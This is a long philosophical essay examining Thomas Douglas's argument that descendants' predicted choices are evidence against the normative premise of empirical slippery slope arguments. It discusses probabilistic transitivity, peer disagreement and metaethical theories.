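# Future Generations' Choices as Evidence about What to Permit Now

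## The argument that descendants' choices are evidence

People often oppose a practice because they expect it to lead to a worse one. Philosophers and lawyers call this a slippery slope argument. For example, critics of voluntary euthanasia, in which a doctor ends the life of a patient who asks for it, have warned that doctors will go on to kill patients who did not ask. Critics of gun registration have warned that it will lead to confiscation.

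An empirical slippery slope argument includes a prediction that permitting one practice now will lead future people to choose a further one. Thomas Douglas (2010), in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments*, pointed out that this prediction can count against the argument. Future people may choose the further practice because they have considered it and believe it right, and after living with the first practice they may know more about the matter than anyone does now. If so, their choice is some reason to think that today's rejection of the further practice is a mistake. The inference fails if the first practice has corrupted the people who make the choice, so its strength depends heavily on how often that happens. The subject belongs both to ethics, because it concerns what to permit, and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and how anyone could have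 evidence for them.

### Logical and empirical slopes

Douglas's point concerns only one of the meanings of "follow". In a logical slippery slope argument, accepting the first practice commits a person to accepting the further one, whether or not anybody adopts it. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey for the journal Philosophy Compass, gives John Keown's case against euthanasia as an example. Keown argues that a doctor who carries out voluntary euthanasia has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgement would equally justify killing a patient who can no longer express a wish. Another logical version gets from one practice to the other by small steps, none of which seems to make a moral difference. Most people who have written on it think it is invalid, because a blurred boundary between two things does not make them the same. A speed limit of 28 or 32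 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but that does not make all speeds equally safe.

An empirical slippery slope argument is a forecast that adopting a first practice will cause people to adopt a further one, for instance because voluntary euthanasia will alter doctors' attitudes to death. The objection is only to consequences, so the first practice may be harmless or even good in itself. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman (2003) list the components: an initial decision that seems acceptable, a later "danger case" that is clearly unacceptable, and a process by which the initial decision makes the danger case more likely. They set aside purely causal chains of events and focus on slopes in which people come to accept certain arguments, because people have to justify what they do in law, ethics and public policy. This focus helps Douglas,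 because if descendants reach the further practice by accepting an argument for it, their choice reflects what they believe.

Real arguments often mix the two kinds. Descendants may move from one case to the next because they see no difference between them, and the forecast doesn't depend on whether they are right. Forecasts also differ in whether they require anyone to change their mind. The survey mentions the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argued that gun owners may have good reason to fear registration because it gives leverage to people who already favour stricter control. Registration could lead to confiscation in this way without anyone revising a moral view, so confiscation would add little to what the present dispute already shows about people's beliefs.

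### Douglas's two-period model

Douglas works with a model of two periods. In the present period, t0, the members of some group, perhaps all of humanity, decide together whether to adopt a first practice, which he labels Mild. In a later period, t1, their descendants look back at that decision and choose whether to adopt a further practice, labelled Extreme, which is an extended or more extreme version of the first. "Descendants" means whoever belongs to the group at t1, so they may include some of the original members, grown older. Within the model, the slippery slope argument has three lines:

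- **Empirical premise:** By adopting the first practice now, we bring it about that our descendants will adopt the further practice.
- **Normative premise:** We should not bring it about that our descendants adopt the further practice.
- **Conclusion:** We should not adopt the first practice.

Many published arguments omit the second line and go straight from the forecast to the conclusion. Douglas supplies it because the conclusion does not follow without it. One thing leading to another is an objection only if the other thing is bad. He also makes the first line stronger than many proponents would. They may say only that descendants might adopt the further practice, or probably will, whereas Douglas writes that they will and then assumes that this is true.

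Douglas assumes the forecast is correct and asks what else would follow from it, whereas most critics of slippery slope arguments dismiss such forecasts as speculative.

### The Evidence Thesis

Douglas answers with the Evidence Thesis: if the first practice would lead descendants to adopt the further one, that fact is evidence that the normative premise is false. Anyone who argues against the first practice by predicting this outcome therefore gives a reason to doubt their own normative premise. Even proving the prediction beyond doubt would not help, because the predicted choice is what Douglas uses as evidence against that premise.

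How much damage this does depends on what "evidence" means, and Douglas uses the word in a weak sense. A is evidence for B when A gives a prima facie reason to believe B. Other reasons may outweigh a prima facie reason, and it may turn out on inspection to have no force at all, unlike a pro tanto reason, which keeps some weight even when it is outweighed. So a person can accept the Evidence Thesis and still hold, in a particular case, that the descendants' choice shows nothing. The weak sense makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also means that the thesis alone never settles whether to permit anything.

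Douglas borrows an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A meteorologist believes there is a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and a layperson who hears this would reasonably move towards her estimate. The meteorologist is the layperson's epistemic superior on this question, meaning she is better placed to judge it because she has better information or is better able to process it. A clairvoyant's belief about the end of the world gives nobody a comparable reason to change their mind. Superiority also depends on the question, so the meteorologist's training doesn't make her a better judge of euthanasia.

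Epistemologists distinguish two ways in which evidence of this sort can fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence for the opposite conclusion, as when three other equally competent meteorologists put the chance of rain at 5 per cent. The first meteorologist's estimate still counts for something. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the original evidence does not bear on the conclusion, as when it emerges that the meteorologist read her figure off last year's chart. The layperson then has no more reason to expect a dry day than a wet one.

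Douglas does not use the terms "rebutting defeater" and "undercutting defeater", but his definition of evidence allows for both. He suggests that the reasons against killing patients who do not want to die are so strong that no choice by our descendants could outweigh them. Such reasons are rebutting defeaters. Corruption is an undercutting defeater because, if the first practice has damaged our descendants' judgement, their choice is no longer evidence about what to permit now.

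Even if we find no defeater, the Evidence Thesis removes only one objection to the first practice. The practice may still be wrong in itself or lead to some other harm.

### Abolition and gene therapy

Douglas illustrates the argument with a preacher's case against freeing the slaves of the United States. The preacher warned that emancipation might lead people to grant further freedoms, until "a colored man might be the next governor" and Black citizens sat in the legislature and on the judges' bench. Douglas takes the passage from Blanchard and Rice's *A debate on slavery* (1846), the printed record of a debate that two Presbyterian pastors held in Cincinnati in October 1845 on whether slave-holding is in itself sinful. The preacher's argument depends on the premise that nobody should grant those further freedoms, which is plainly false. Douglas claims that the preacher had evidence available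 that it was false, because on his own account people who had lived with abolition would choose to go further.

The case is persuasive partly because we have hindsight. As Douglas observes, we can now see that the later judgements in favour of Black governors and judges were correct. But a person in 1845 had no such hindsight, and the example doesn't show how they could have told this slope from one on which later generations went wrong. A critic could choose a slope of the latter kind and draw the opposite lesson. The example does establish the more modest point that a warning can be an accurate forecast and still have no force as an objection.

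Gene therapy is a harder case because the answer is still open. Douglas uses "gene therapy" to mean using genetic interventions to treat disease, and "genetic enhancement" to mean using them to augment the capacities of people who have no disease. Some opponents of therapy (Douglas cites Jeremy Rifkin's *Algeny*) have argued that therapy will lead to enhancement, that we should not bring enhancement about (the normative premise), and that we should therefore not engage in therapy. If their forecast is true, people who had lived with gene therapy, and had seen what it does and where it goes wrong, would choose to enhance themselves. It was never obvious that bringing enhancement about would be wrong, and the other reasons are so evenly matched that even a modest new one could matter. Douglas thinks the descendants' choice might give us a decisive reason to drop the normative premise.

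### Future approval as evidence and as standard

Douglas claims that descendants' choices are evidence about what is right, which presupposes that descendants can be wrong. Their approval is like a weather forecast, which is a reason to expect rain but doesn't cause it. His claim is easy to confuse with the view that later generations' approval makes a practice right. Karl Popper called that view "moral futurism" and attacked it in *The Open Society and its Enemies* (1945), in the part of the book on Marx's ethics. If moral futurism were true, anyone who knew which values were going to prevail would know how to act.

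Moral futurism and the view that future approval is evidence lead to different conclusions when the approval has a bad source. Suppose a government is going to drug its citizens until they approve of slavery. A moral futurist has to conclude that slavery is right, because the citizens will approve of it. Someone who treats approval as evidence can dismiss it, because the drug would have produced the same approval whether slavery was right or wrong. This makes the evidential position more plausible, but also much harder to apply, because it requires knowing why descendants will make a choice, while a moral futurist needs to know only what they will choose.

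Complaints that slippery slope arguments favour the present over the future are older than Douglas's article. In a footnote he refers readers to Rizzo and Whitman for "a related objection", which they set out in order to rebut. According to this objection, which they call the presentism objection, a decision that looks bad today need not look bad tomorrow, and if people do take the final step, it must look desirable to them then. The slippery slope argument therefore privileges the current point of view and ignores the possibility of new values. Rizzo and Whitman have changing preferences in mind, and this form of the objection doesn't require any truth about which preferences are better. It objects to partiality towards the present, whereas Douglas's objection is that present people may be mistaken.

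Rizzo and Whitman reply, first, that a decision can be sensible in its circumstances even when those circumstances are undesirable, and that present decisions help to create them. For example, they note elsewhere in their article that once the public pays for everyone's health care, it has a stronger financial incentive to regulate how people live. Voters might then be right to regulate, even though earlier voters might have been right to avoid creating that incentive. This reply also has some force against Douglas, because it shows how descendants could be right to adopt the further practice although we should not have led them to it.

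They also reply that people who foresee a change in values need not be indifferent to it. Such people can appeal to "meta-values", which are standards for choosing among sets of values, and they can bind later decision-makers, as judges try to do when they set precedents. This reply is less effective against the Evidence Thesis, because we hold our meta-values now, just as we hold our view of the further practice, and the disagreement of better-informed descendants could be evidence that the meta-values are mistaken too.

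### The three steps of the inference

Between the forecast that descendants would adopt the further practice and the conclusion that we may have been wrong to resist it lie several separate claims. Douglas sets them out as three propositions, all of them about descendants who have lived with the first practice:

1. The fact that they would choose the further practice is evidence that they would sincerely believe they should adopt it.
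2. The fact that they would sincerely believe this is evidence that they actually should adopt it.
3. The fact that they should adopt it is evidence that we should bring it about that they do.

Douglas joins the three into the Evidence Thesis by assuming that evidence is transitive: if A is evidence for B, and B is evidence for C, then A is evidence for C.

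## From what descendants choose to whether they are right

The first two steps of Douglas's inference go from what descendants would choose to what they would believe, and from what they would believe to what is true. Each step is plausible alone, but joining them requires a condition that Douglas does not state.

### From choice to belief

Douglas concedes at the start that people often act without believing that they should. In many cases they don't think about what they ought to do, and they sometimes act against their moral beliefs because they are weak-willed or coerced. These cases don't defeat his argument because it requires only a correlation between belief and choice. Someone who comes to believe that they should do something generally becomes more likely to do it. Correlation is symmetrical, so someone who makes a choice is also more likely to believe that they should make it.

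This shows that the choice is some evidence of belief, but not how much. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely descendants would be to make the same choice without the belief. Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident that they will believe in the further practice, and that they are 90 per cent likely to adopt it if they do. If they would be only 10 per cent likely to adopt it without believing in it, learning that they adopt it raises our confidence to 90 per cent. If they would be 80 per cent likely to adopt it anyway, because it is cheap or profitable, our confidence rises only to 53 per cent.

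One of the slippery slope arguments on Douglas's list is that if we let the police put cameras on street lamps, our descendants will let them keep the recordings permanently. Douglas suggests that descendants might do this because using the cameras showed them the advantages of an archive. But they might also do it because storage became cheap and nobody deleted the recordings. In that case they would have the practice without having formed a view about it. A whole society can also be weak-willed, as when a country goes on burning coal for decades while most of its citizens think it should stop.

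The model also treats descendants as a group that decides together, but real groups decide through courts, legislatures and agencies. If nine judges permit the further practice, their ruling is evidence of what they believe, and perhaps only of what they believe the law requires. A legislature can pass a measure as part of a bargain even if most of its members dislike it. When a few people choose for everyone else, we can infer at most what those few believe, and they may have a stake in the outcome.

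A different problem arises when everyone chooses separately. Parents might pay for genetic enhancement because other parents do and they don't want their own child to fall behind. Each may sincerely believe that they should do it, given what the others are doing, but also that it would be better if nobody did. Their conduct would make the slippery slope forecast true. But Douglas's argument requires them to believe that the group should adopt the practice, and these parents believe it shouldn't.

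### From belief to truth

Sincerity is not enough for the second step, since a clairvoyant can be sincere and still be wrong. Douglas relies on a principle he thinks most people would accept, that we should treat someone's belief as evidence if that person is our epistemic superior on the question. So he has to show that descendants would be better judges of the further practice than we are, but a typical slippery slope argument contains very little information about them. According to Douglas, we know only that they will adopt the further practice because of the first, that they may sincerely believe they should, and that they will live in a world that already has the first practice.

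Their choice doesn't show that they are good judges, because bad judges could make it too. They might adopt the further practice out of an irrational attachment to the kind of thing they grew up with, or because they have learned that the risks are small. Douglas thinks their disagreement with us is equally unhelpful. If one side is the better judge, the disagreement is just as easy to explain whether that side is them or us.

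This holds only when the question is open. Suppose the better judge gets questions of this kind right 80 per cent of the time and the worse judge 60 per cent, independently of each other. If the further practice is equally likely to be right or wrong before we consult either of them, the chance that we reject it and descendants accept it is 22 per cent whichever of us judges better. Now suppose that strong reasons against the practice, apart from anyone's verdict, make it 90 per cent likely to be wrong. The chance that we reject it and they accept it is then 30 per cent if we are the better judges and 14 per cent if they are, so the disagreement favours the view that we judge better by slightly more than two to one. Douglas can accept this result, because he directs the Evidence Thesis mainly at practices whose wrongness is uncertain. But it does mean that he cannot be even-handed about who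 judges better for every slope.

### What people learn from the first practice

That leaves the fact that descendants will have lived with the first practice, so they will presumably know something about its risks and benefits. Douglas adds that they will probably know more of the arguments on both sides, because adopting the practice is likely to stimulate debate. He concludes that they will almost certainly be better informed than we are about "whether they should do Mild". Mild is his label for the first practice, but the argument requires them to be better informed about Extreme, the further one. He presumably meant Extreme, since he has just claimed that people who know the risks and benefits of Mild will thereby know something about more extreme versions of it. The conclusion about Extreme depends on that claim, but he gives no argument for it.

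How much carries over depends on what the two practices have in common. Doctors who have edited genes for forty years to treat disease will know how often an edit goes wrong and whether harm appears late in life, and most of that will also apply to healthy people. But they will not know whether a risk worth taking to cure a fatal disease is worth taking to improve someone's memory, or what happens to schools and workplaces when some families can buy enhancement and others can't.

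Less carries over in the camera case. After some years the police will know how often recordings help to solve crimes. But a major worry about a permanent archive is what a later government could do with decades of recordings, and nobody can learn that from a system that deletes its tapes after a month. Far more carries over in the case of abolition. The preacher who feared Black governors and judges presumably relied in part on beliefs about what Black people were capable of, and people who lived alongside free Black citizens had ample opportunity to learn that those beliefs were false.

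Timing also limits what we can learn from descendants' choices, because in the two-period model they choose the further practice before they have lived with it. They know the first practice by experience and should forecast the further one better than we can, but they are still only forecasting. If they still approved of the further practice after twenty years, that would be stronger evidence than their decision to start it, provided that those years had not damaged their judgement.

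Experience of the first practice gives descendants more information, but Douglas offers no reason to think it makes them better at processing it. Whether information is enough depends on why we reject the further practice. Descendants who have good grounds for thinking enhancement safe know something relevant to our objection if we reject it as dangerous, but not if we reject it because we think parents have no business choosing their children's traits.

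Factual and moral reasons partly overlap. People who live with a practice meet those it affects, and may notice harms or benefits that nobody had thought to look for. The objection that parents would love a designed child less is a moral one, but it has a factual part that people could test over time. More debate should also help, at least if those who bear the burdens can take part. So experience can improve moral judgement indirectly, but it helps least with judgements that never depended on outcomes, such as the judgement that nobody may kill a person who wants to live.

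We also know what it is like to live without the first practice, which descendants mostly won't. Douglas doesn't count this in our favour. Our advantage is probably smaller than theirs, since they will have our books and records and we have none of theirs. But it could matter a good deal if the first practice gradually removed something that people would miss only if they remembered it.

This suggests that we can apply the second step to a particular slope by listing our reasons for rejecting the further practice and asking which of them people could test by living with the first practice. Our descendants' belief is real evidence against the reasons people could test this way, and much weaker evidence against the rest.

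When most of our reasons are untestable, descendants may be no better placed to judge than we are. Douglas leaves open whether the beliefs of equals count as evidence. On the Equal Weight View they count for a great deal, because two equally good judges who disagree about the same evidence should split the difference. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that this lets people make an irrational belief reasonable merely by holding it, since the distribution of opinion would completely override the original evidence. He proposes the Total Evidence View, on which the right response depends on both the original evidence and the fact that the judges disagree. Neither view makes an equal's belief worthless, so the second step can hold even if descendants are not better judges than we are. But if Kelly is right, the belief of equals may give us very little reason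 to change our minds when our original reasons are good.

### Whether the two steps can be joined

Douglas links the steps of his argument by assuming that evidence is transitive. If "evidence for" means "raises the probability of", the assumption is false. Roche gives a counterexample in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, using a card drawn at random from a standard pack. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond to zero.

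The same thing can happen with descendants' choices. Imagine 100 equally likely futures in which we have adopted the first practice:

| What descendants do | Number of futures | Futures in which the further practice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Choose it and believe it right | 30 | 16 |
| Choose it without believing it right | 20 | 4 |
| Believe it right without choosing it | 10 | 8 |
| Neither choose it nor believe it right | 40 | 16 |
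| All futures | 100 | 44 |

Descendants believe the practice right in 40 of the 100 futures, and in 30 of the 50 in which they choose it, so learning that they choose it raises the probability that they believe it right from 40 to 60 per cent. The practice is right in 44 of the 100 futures, and in 24 of the 40 in which they believe it right, so learning that they believe it right raises the probability that it is right from 44 to 60 per cent. Douglas's first two propositions are therefore true here. Yet the practice is right in only 20 of the 50 futures in which descendants choose it, so learning that they choose it lowers the probability that it is right from 44 to 40 per cent.

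Figures like these could arise if, in some futures, a few people can profit from the further practice at the expense of others. The profit makes descendants more likely to adopt the practice, while the harm makes it less likely to be right. Their choice is then evidence both that they believe in the practice and that some people are exploiting others, and the exploitation counts against the practice slightly more than the belief counts in its favour.

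Shogenji (2003), in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support*, proved that such a chain holds if the middle link "screens off" the first link from the last. In this case that means that once we know whether descendants believe the practice right, learning whether they choose it makes no further difference to the probability that it is right. Writing C for the choice, B for the belief and R for the practice's being right, the condition is:

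P(R | C and B) = P(R | B), and P(R | C and not-B) = P(R | not-B)

When this condition holds, P(R | C) and P(R) are both weighted averages of the same two numbers, P(R | B) and P(R | not-B). They differ only in how much weight falls on P(R | B), which is P(B | C) in one average and P(B) in the other. Subtracting one average from the other gives:

P(R | C) − P(R) = [P(R | B) − P(R | not-B)] × [P(B | C) − P(B)]

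If the choice raises the probability of belief and belief raises the probability of rightness, both brackets are positive, so the choice must also raise the probability of rightness. In the table, the condition fails. Among futures in which descendants believe the practice right, it is right in 60 per cent overall but in only 53 per cent of those in which they also choose it. Among futures in which they don't believe it right, it is right in 33 per cent overall but in only 20 per cent of those in which they choose it.

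Shogenji argued that the condition usually holds when the original evidence is testimony. If we already know whether a card is red, a witness's report that it is red normally doesn't help us further in guessing its suit. The condition is less likely to hold for choices, because people choose under the influence of money, habit and pressure, which can also affect whether what they choose is right.

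Douglas does not need the full condition, however. Roche showed that a weaker one is enough, which requires only that the choice never lowers the probability of rightness once we know what descendants believe. The choice may raise that probability, since people who act on a belief may have thought about it harder than people who merely hold it. But even this weaker condition is a substantial assumption for slopes on which someone stands to gain from the further practice.

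Even when the chain holds, it weakens with each added link. If belief did screen off choice in the example, and the other relevant probabilities stayed the same, the choice would raise the probability of rightness by only about 5 points, from 44 to about 49 per cent, although the first link gives an increase of 20 points and the second an increase of 16. Douglas still has a third link to add.

He might reply that he defined evidence as a prima facie reason to believe something, and said nothing about probability. But prima facie reasons are not transitive either. The fact that a card is a heart is a reason to think it is red, and the fact that a card is red is some reason to think it is a diamond, but the fact that a card is a heart is not even a prima facie reason to think it is a diamond. Stricter definitions of evidence have the same problem. Roche returned to the question in *Evidential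 Support, Transitivity, and Screening-Off* (2015), where he considered definitions that require a high probability, a large increase in probability, or both. Transitivity can fail even when each link meets the strictest of these. Learning that an animal is a penguin makes it certain that it is a bird. Learning that a vertebrate is a bird greatly raises the probability that it can fly, and makes that probability high, because most birds can fly and most other vertebrates can't. But learning that an animal is a penguin is not evidence that it can fly, because penguins don't fly.

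A better repair is to shorten the inference by starting from what descendants believe, not just what they choose. In the table, descendants both choose the practice and believe it right in 30 futures, and it is right in 16 of them (53 per cent, compared with 44 per cent overall). So even here, a forecast that descendants will choose the practice and believe it right is evidence for the practice, although a forecast of the choice alone is evidence against it. Anyone using the Evidence Thesis should therefore look for forecasts of what descendants will think, but many slippery slope arguments predict only what descendants will do.

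### Whether a predicted choice is new information

A layperson learns from a meteorologist because she has seen data that the layperson hasn't. Our descendants have not seen anything yet, so we have only our own prediction of what they will think, based on what we know now. Suppose we predict that they will take up enhancement because parents like to give their children advantages and doctors tend to find new uses for treatments. We knew both of those things when we concluded that enhancement was wrong. It is hard to see how we could learn anything more about enhancement by working out a consequence of facts we had already taken into account.

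This objection succeeds when the prediction is based on incentives, habit or falling costs, because these would support the same prediction whether the further practice was right or wrong. It also largely succeeds when we can already state the argument that will persuade descendants, because we can then assess that argument ourselves, and knowing that it will persuade people adds little to our assessment.

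The objection does not apply to some other grounds. Suppose another country adopted the first practice a generation ago, and its people saw the results and went on to the further practice. Their opinion rests on observations we have not made. But in this case they supply the evidence, and we could learn from them without mentioning our descendants. A record of earlier cases in which people tried something similar, decided to go further and turned out to be right would also be informative. So would a prediction from forecasters with a good track record whose grounds we don't share. If they tell us that well-informed descendants will approve of enhancement, we learn roughly which way the future evidence will point without learning what it is.

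A prediction can show that someone's opinions are inconsistent even if it contains no new information. Suppose an opponent of enhancement is 90 per cent sure that it is wrong, and also thinks that descendants, with their greater experience, would judge it correctly four times out of five. This person should think there is only a 26 per cent chance that descendants will approve of enhancement (18 points from its being wrong and their misjudging it, and 8 from its being right and their judging it correctly). Yet in making the slippery slope argument, they predict approval with complete confidence. To be consistent, they would have to become less sure of the prediction, think less highly of descendants' judgement, or become less sure that enhancement is wrong. If they keep their opinion of descendants and treat the approval as a fact, their confidence that enhancement is wrong should fall from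 90 to 69 per cent.

This may be the better way to understand Douglas, who describes a "tension" between the two premises. Tension can exist between beliefs a person has held all along. But it leaves open which to revise, and an opponent of enhancement who had never thought much of descendants' judgement would feel no tension.

### Disagreement that may never happen

If we decide against the first practice, nobody at t1 will have lived with it, and the disagreement Douglas appeals to will never take place. He doesn't think this matters. In a footnote that refers to Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he suggests that perhaps we should learn from the beliefs of all possible people. But he cannot want them all to count equally. For almost any moral claim, there could be a well-informed person who accepts it and another who rejects it, so the opinion of our own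 descendants would then make no difference.

Kelly raised merely possible disagreement as a problem for the view that disagreement should lower our confidence. Whether anyone actually disagrees, he pointed out, can be "an extremely contingent and fragile matter", which may depend on things that have nothing to do with the truth. In *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, Barnett and Li develop a case he suggested. A tyrant who can see the future kills the 1,000 people who would have come to believe some proposition. The 1,000 survivors all believe the opposite. If they know what the tyrant did, their unanimity should give them little reassurance. But the bare fact that an equally competent person *could* have disagreed is no reason for doubt. If it were, we would have to suspend judgement about nearly everything.

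Barnett and Li explain the difference by comparing people to coins. In their example, a warehouse is full of coins with a proposition on one side and its negation on the other, each weighted towards the true side. We could find out which side is true by flipping many of them. If someone vaporised every coin that was about to land on the negation, we should still count those coins, since we know how they would have landed. But we learn nothing about how an unflipped coin is likely to land from the fact that it could land on the negation. On their account, a possible opinion counts as evidence when it comes from a properly drawn sample of judges who are reliable and at least partly independent.

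A forecast about descendants can pass this test because it predicts how particular people would judge, whereas the bare possibility of disagreement predicts nothing. A society that rejects the first practice even resembles the tyrant in one way, since it keeps the people who would have disagreed from ever doing so, though it harms no one. But the sample has to be fair. A philosopher who searched every possible practice for one whose adopters would end up approving of slavery would surely find one, but those adopters' approval would show nothing because they were picked for it. Real slippery slope arguments involve a milder form of this selection. People publish warnings about policies that might lead to enhancement, but have no reason to write about policies that might turn the public against enhancement. Counting the approving descendants in these warnings would therefore give a badly skewed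 sample.

The judges must also be somewhat independent, though Barnett and Li point out that independence can be a matter of degree. In one of their examples, each coin tends to land the same way as the coin before it. The first has a 75 per cent chance of landing on the truth, but the majority of five flips is right about 91 per cent of the time. Descendants could influence one another to that extent and still be informative as a group. It would be worse if the first practice had pushed them all in the same direction, because asking more of them would not correct the error.

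Ballantyne's *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014) argues that we may have to abandon some of our philosophical beliefs once we consider all the people who might have been doing philosophy today. According to a 2012 post about one of his talks on the blog Rationally Speaking, some of these people died young and others went into different professions, and in nearby possible worlds some of them might have found defeaters for arguments that we now accept. Presumably they would have found faults in arguments both for and against enhancement, so this reasoning supports less confidence on both sides. A forecast about descendants is more specific, because it predicts which side people with experience of the first practice would take.

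## From what descendants should do to what we should permit

If the first two steps of the inference succeed, our descendants would be right to adopt the further practice. Douglas's third proposition is that this is evidence that we should lead them to adopt it. The two judgements concern different acts, because descendants decide whether to enhance themselves, while we decide whether to start something that will lead them to do so. Douglas connects the acts by arguing that if descendants should adopt the practice, that must be because it is objectively good, and that people should promote what is objectively good, other things being equal.

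### Theories that tie "should" to a time

Douglas concedes that some moral theories break this connection. One is a variant of the present-aim theory that Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), on which an agent should do something at a given time if and only if doing it would satisfy some aim the agent has at that time. Another is a version of cultural relativism, on which an agent should do something at a given time if and only if it complies with a certain kind of norm that the agent's cultural group endorses at that time. Douglas calls both theories "present relative". On either theory, our descendants could be right to enhance themselves, given their aims or norms, and we could be wrong to lead them to it, given ours.

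Douglas replies that such theories are controversial, and that most people who make slippery slope arguments show no sign of accepting them. He also points out that on a present-relative theory, the fact that descendants should adopt the practice is irrelevant to what we should do, so it doesn't count against our bringing the practice about. If we don't know which kind of theory is true, the fact therefore counts in favour on balance, because it supports bringing the practice about on one kind and makes no difference on the other. For example, suppose we are 60 per cent confident in a theory of objective good, on which the fact makes it 20 percentage points more likely that we should bring the practice about. If the rest of our confidence goes to present-relative theories, the overall increase is 12 points.

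This calculation assumes that our confidence in each theory stays the same, but it might change. Suppose we divide our confidence evenly between a theory of objective good and cultural relativism. If relativism is true, descendants who choose the further practice very probably have norms that endorse it, so suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they should adopt it. There is no chance that we should bring it about, because our norms condemn it. If the objective theory is true, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that they should adopt it. Suppose the chance that we should bring it about is also 40 per cent, but rises to 50 per cent if they should adopt it. The overall probability that we should bring it about is initially 20 per cent. Learning that descendants should adopt the practice raises our confidence in relativism to 69 per cent, because this was more likely under relativism,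 and the overall probability that we should bring it about falls to 15 per cent.

Douglas can avoid this problem by starting from what descendants choose. People are presumably no more likely to choose enhancement if relativism is true than if it is false, so their choice doesn't change our confidence in the theories, and his reply works. As with the transitivity problem, the inference is safer with fewer steps.

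In a footnote, Douglas adds that the fact would be some evidence even on a present-relative theory if descendants' aims or norms were correlated with ours, positively or negatively. A positive correlation seems likely, since children learn many of their values from the people who raise them. If our descendants' norms permit enhancement, that may be because they have thought through a concern for health and opportunity that we share. A negative correlation is also possible, for instance if each generation rebels against its parents, and would make the fact evidence against bringing the practice about. Either correlation matters mainly where we are unsure what our own values imply. If we already know our own norms, we learn little more about them from our descendants' norms, just as we learn little about a man's height from his brother's once we have measured him.

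### Theories that favour our present values

Douglas says he has found no plausible theory on which the evidence is contrary. But the present-aim theory can have this result even without any correlation, because people's present aims are often about the future. Suppose the founders of a strict religious community want their grandchildren to keep the faith. They are deciding whether to send their children to secular universities, and they learn that if they do, their grandchildren will have new aims, which leaving the community would satisfy. On the present-aim theory, those grandchildren should leave. For the founders, this is worse news than hearing that the grandchildren would drift away out of laziness while still believing, since lapsed believers may come back and people with different aims probably won't. So the fact that the grandchildren should leave gives the founders a reason not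 to send their children to university. If the founders most wanted their grandchildren to live by their own convictions, the same fact would be a reason to send them.

On a more ambitious theory, our values would also determine what our descendants should do. Descendants could then be right to adopt the further practice only if our values supported it. The third step would hold on this theory, but the second would usually fail, because descendants' sincere beliefs would not show what our values require unless descendants understood those values better than we do.

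Both theories apply to every generation, which is a drawback. If the preacher of 1845 wanted no Black American ever to hold office, the present-aim theory gave him a reason to oppose abolition. If each generation's values had authority over the next, his might even have some authority over people today. Most people who make slippery slope arguments would reject these results, because they think the further practice is wrong and not merely contrary to what they want. But anyone who finds either theory even slightly plausible can weigh it against the objective theory, so Douglas's comparison now has a theory on both sides.

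### Expressivism and constructivism

Many philosophers accept neither a present-relative theory nor a theory of objective good. Expressivists, for example, think that moral statements express attitudes, such as approval, and do not describe moral facts. This doesn't make "should" relative to the agent's time, because someone who says that descendants should enhance themselves expresses her own attitude, not theirs. If she approves of their doing it, she can't consistently condemn leading them to it unless she can point to a relevant difference between the two. The third step is therefore about as strong for her as for someone who believes in objective good.

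The second step is harder for an expressivist, who needs a reason to let descendants' attitudes guide her own. Expressivists often explain moral error by saying that an attitude is mistaken if its holder would give it up after becoming better informed or more sympathetic. Descendants' attitudes could then give her evidence of what she would think after such an improvement.

Constructivists think moral truths depend on what people would accept, or on what follows from their values, when they reason properly. Some follow Kant and believe all reasoners would arrive at the same principles, whenever they lived. If so, descendants who judge correctly are applying principles that also apply to us. Others follow Hume and believe what a person should do depends on that person's own values. On this present-relative view, people can still be wrong about what their values imply, and descendants who have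 inherited our values may have worked this out better than we have.

So the third step requires only a standard that applies both to us and to our descendants, which is less than Douglas's talk of objective good suggests. Expressivists and Kantian constructivists can accept such a standard.

### When the first practice changes the circumstances

A shared standard can still lead to different conclusions in different circumstances. Someone who has borrowed money should repay it, but that is no reason to get into debt. R. Jay Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, gives the example of firefighters who rescue people from a burning building. We can be glad they did this without being at all glad about the fire.

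The same can happen on a slippery slope. Suppose that once the police have cameras on street lamps, some officers will misuse the recordings, and a permanent archive would let citizens prove it. Suppose also that a town without cameras has a value of 80, a town with cameras and an archive 60, and a town with cameras but no archive 40. Descendants who already have the cameras are right to set up the archive, because it raises the value from 40 to 60. By the same values, we should not put up the cameras, because even with an archive the value would fall from 80 to 60.

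Rizzo and Whitman's example of public health care, which gives voters a financial reason to regulate how people live, has the same structure. Many legal cases do too. In Rizzo and Whitman's theory, rules influence particular decisions, and more general theories influence the choice of rules. A judge who inherits a rule may be right to apply it to a new case even if an earlier court should never have adopted it.

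Douglas's third step is safe when the reasons for the further practice do not depend on anything the first practice changed. Letting Black Americans hold office was right for reasons that already applied in 1845, so people who came to see those reasons later were also right about the earlier period. The archive is different because the main reason for it is a danger the cameras created.

In unclear cases, it would help to know whether descendants think a society without the first practice should stay as it is. They might think so even if they also think that they themselves should adopt the further practice. Their opinion about that society would bear directly on our decision. But they may find it hard to wish that their own history had been different, even if they judge it accurately.

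### Harman on being glad afterwards

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined a common way of making decisions, in which a person predicts that if she does something she will be glad she did it, and concludes that she should do it. Harman reasoned this way when choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She uses "glad" to mean preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than to mean "happy".

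The reasoning seems sound in the case of the paper, but Harman describes cases in which it doesn't. The parents of a deaf baby can give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech. They know that without it he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf man, with a character and friendships largely shaped by his deafness. They will love him as he is and be glad that they refused the implant, and he will probably be glad too. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can likewise predict that she will love her child and won't wish that she had waited. Someone considering the Army Reserves in peacetime can predict that service will make him tougher and more respectful of authority, and that he will come to value those traits, although he doesn't now.

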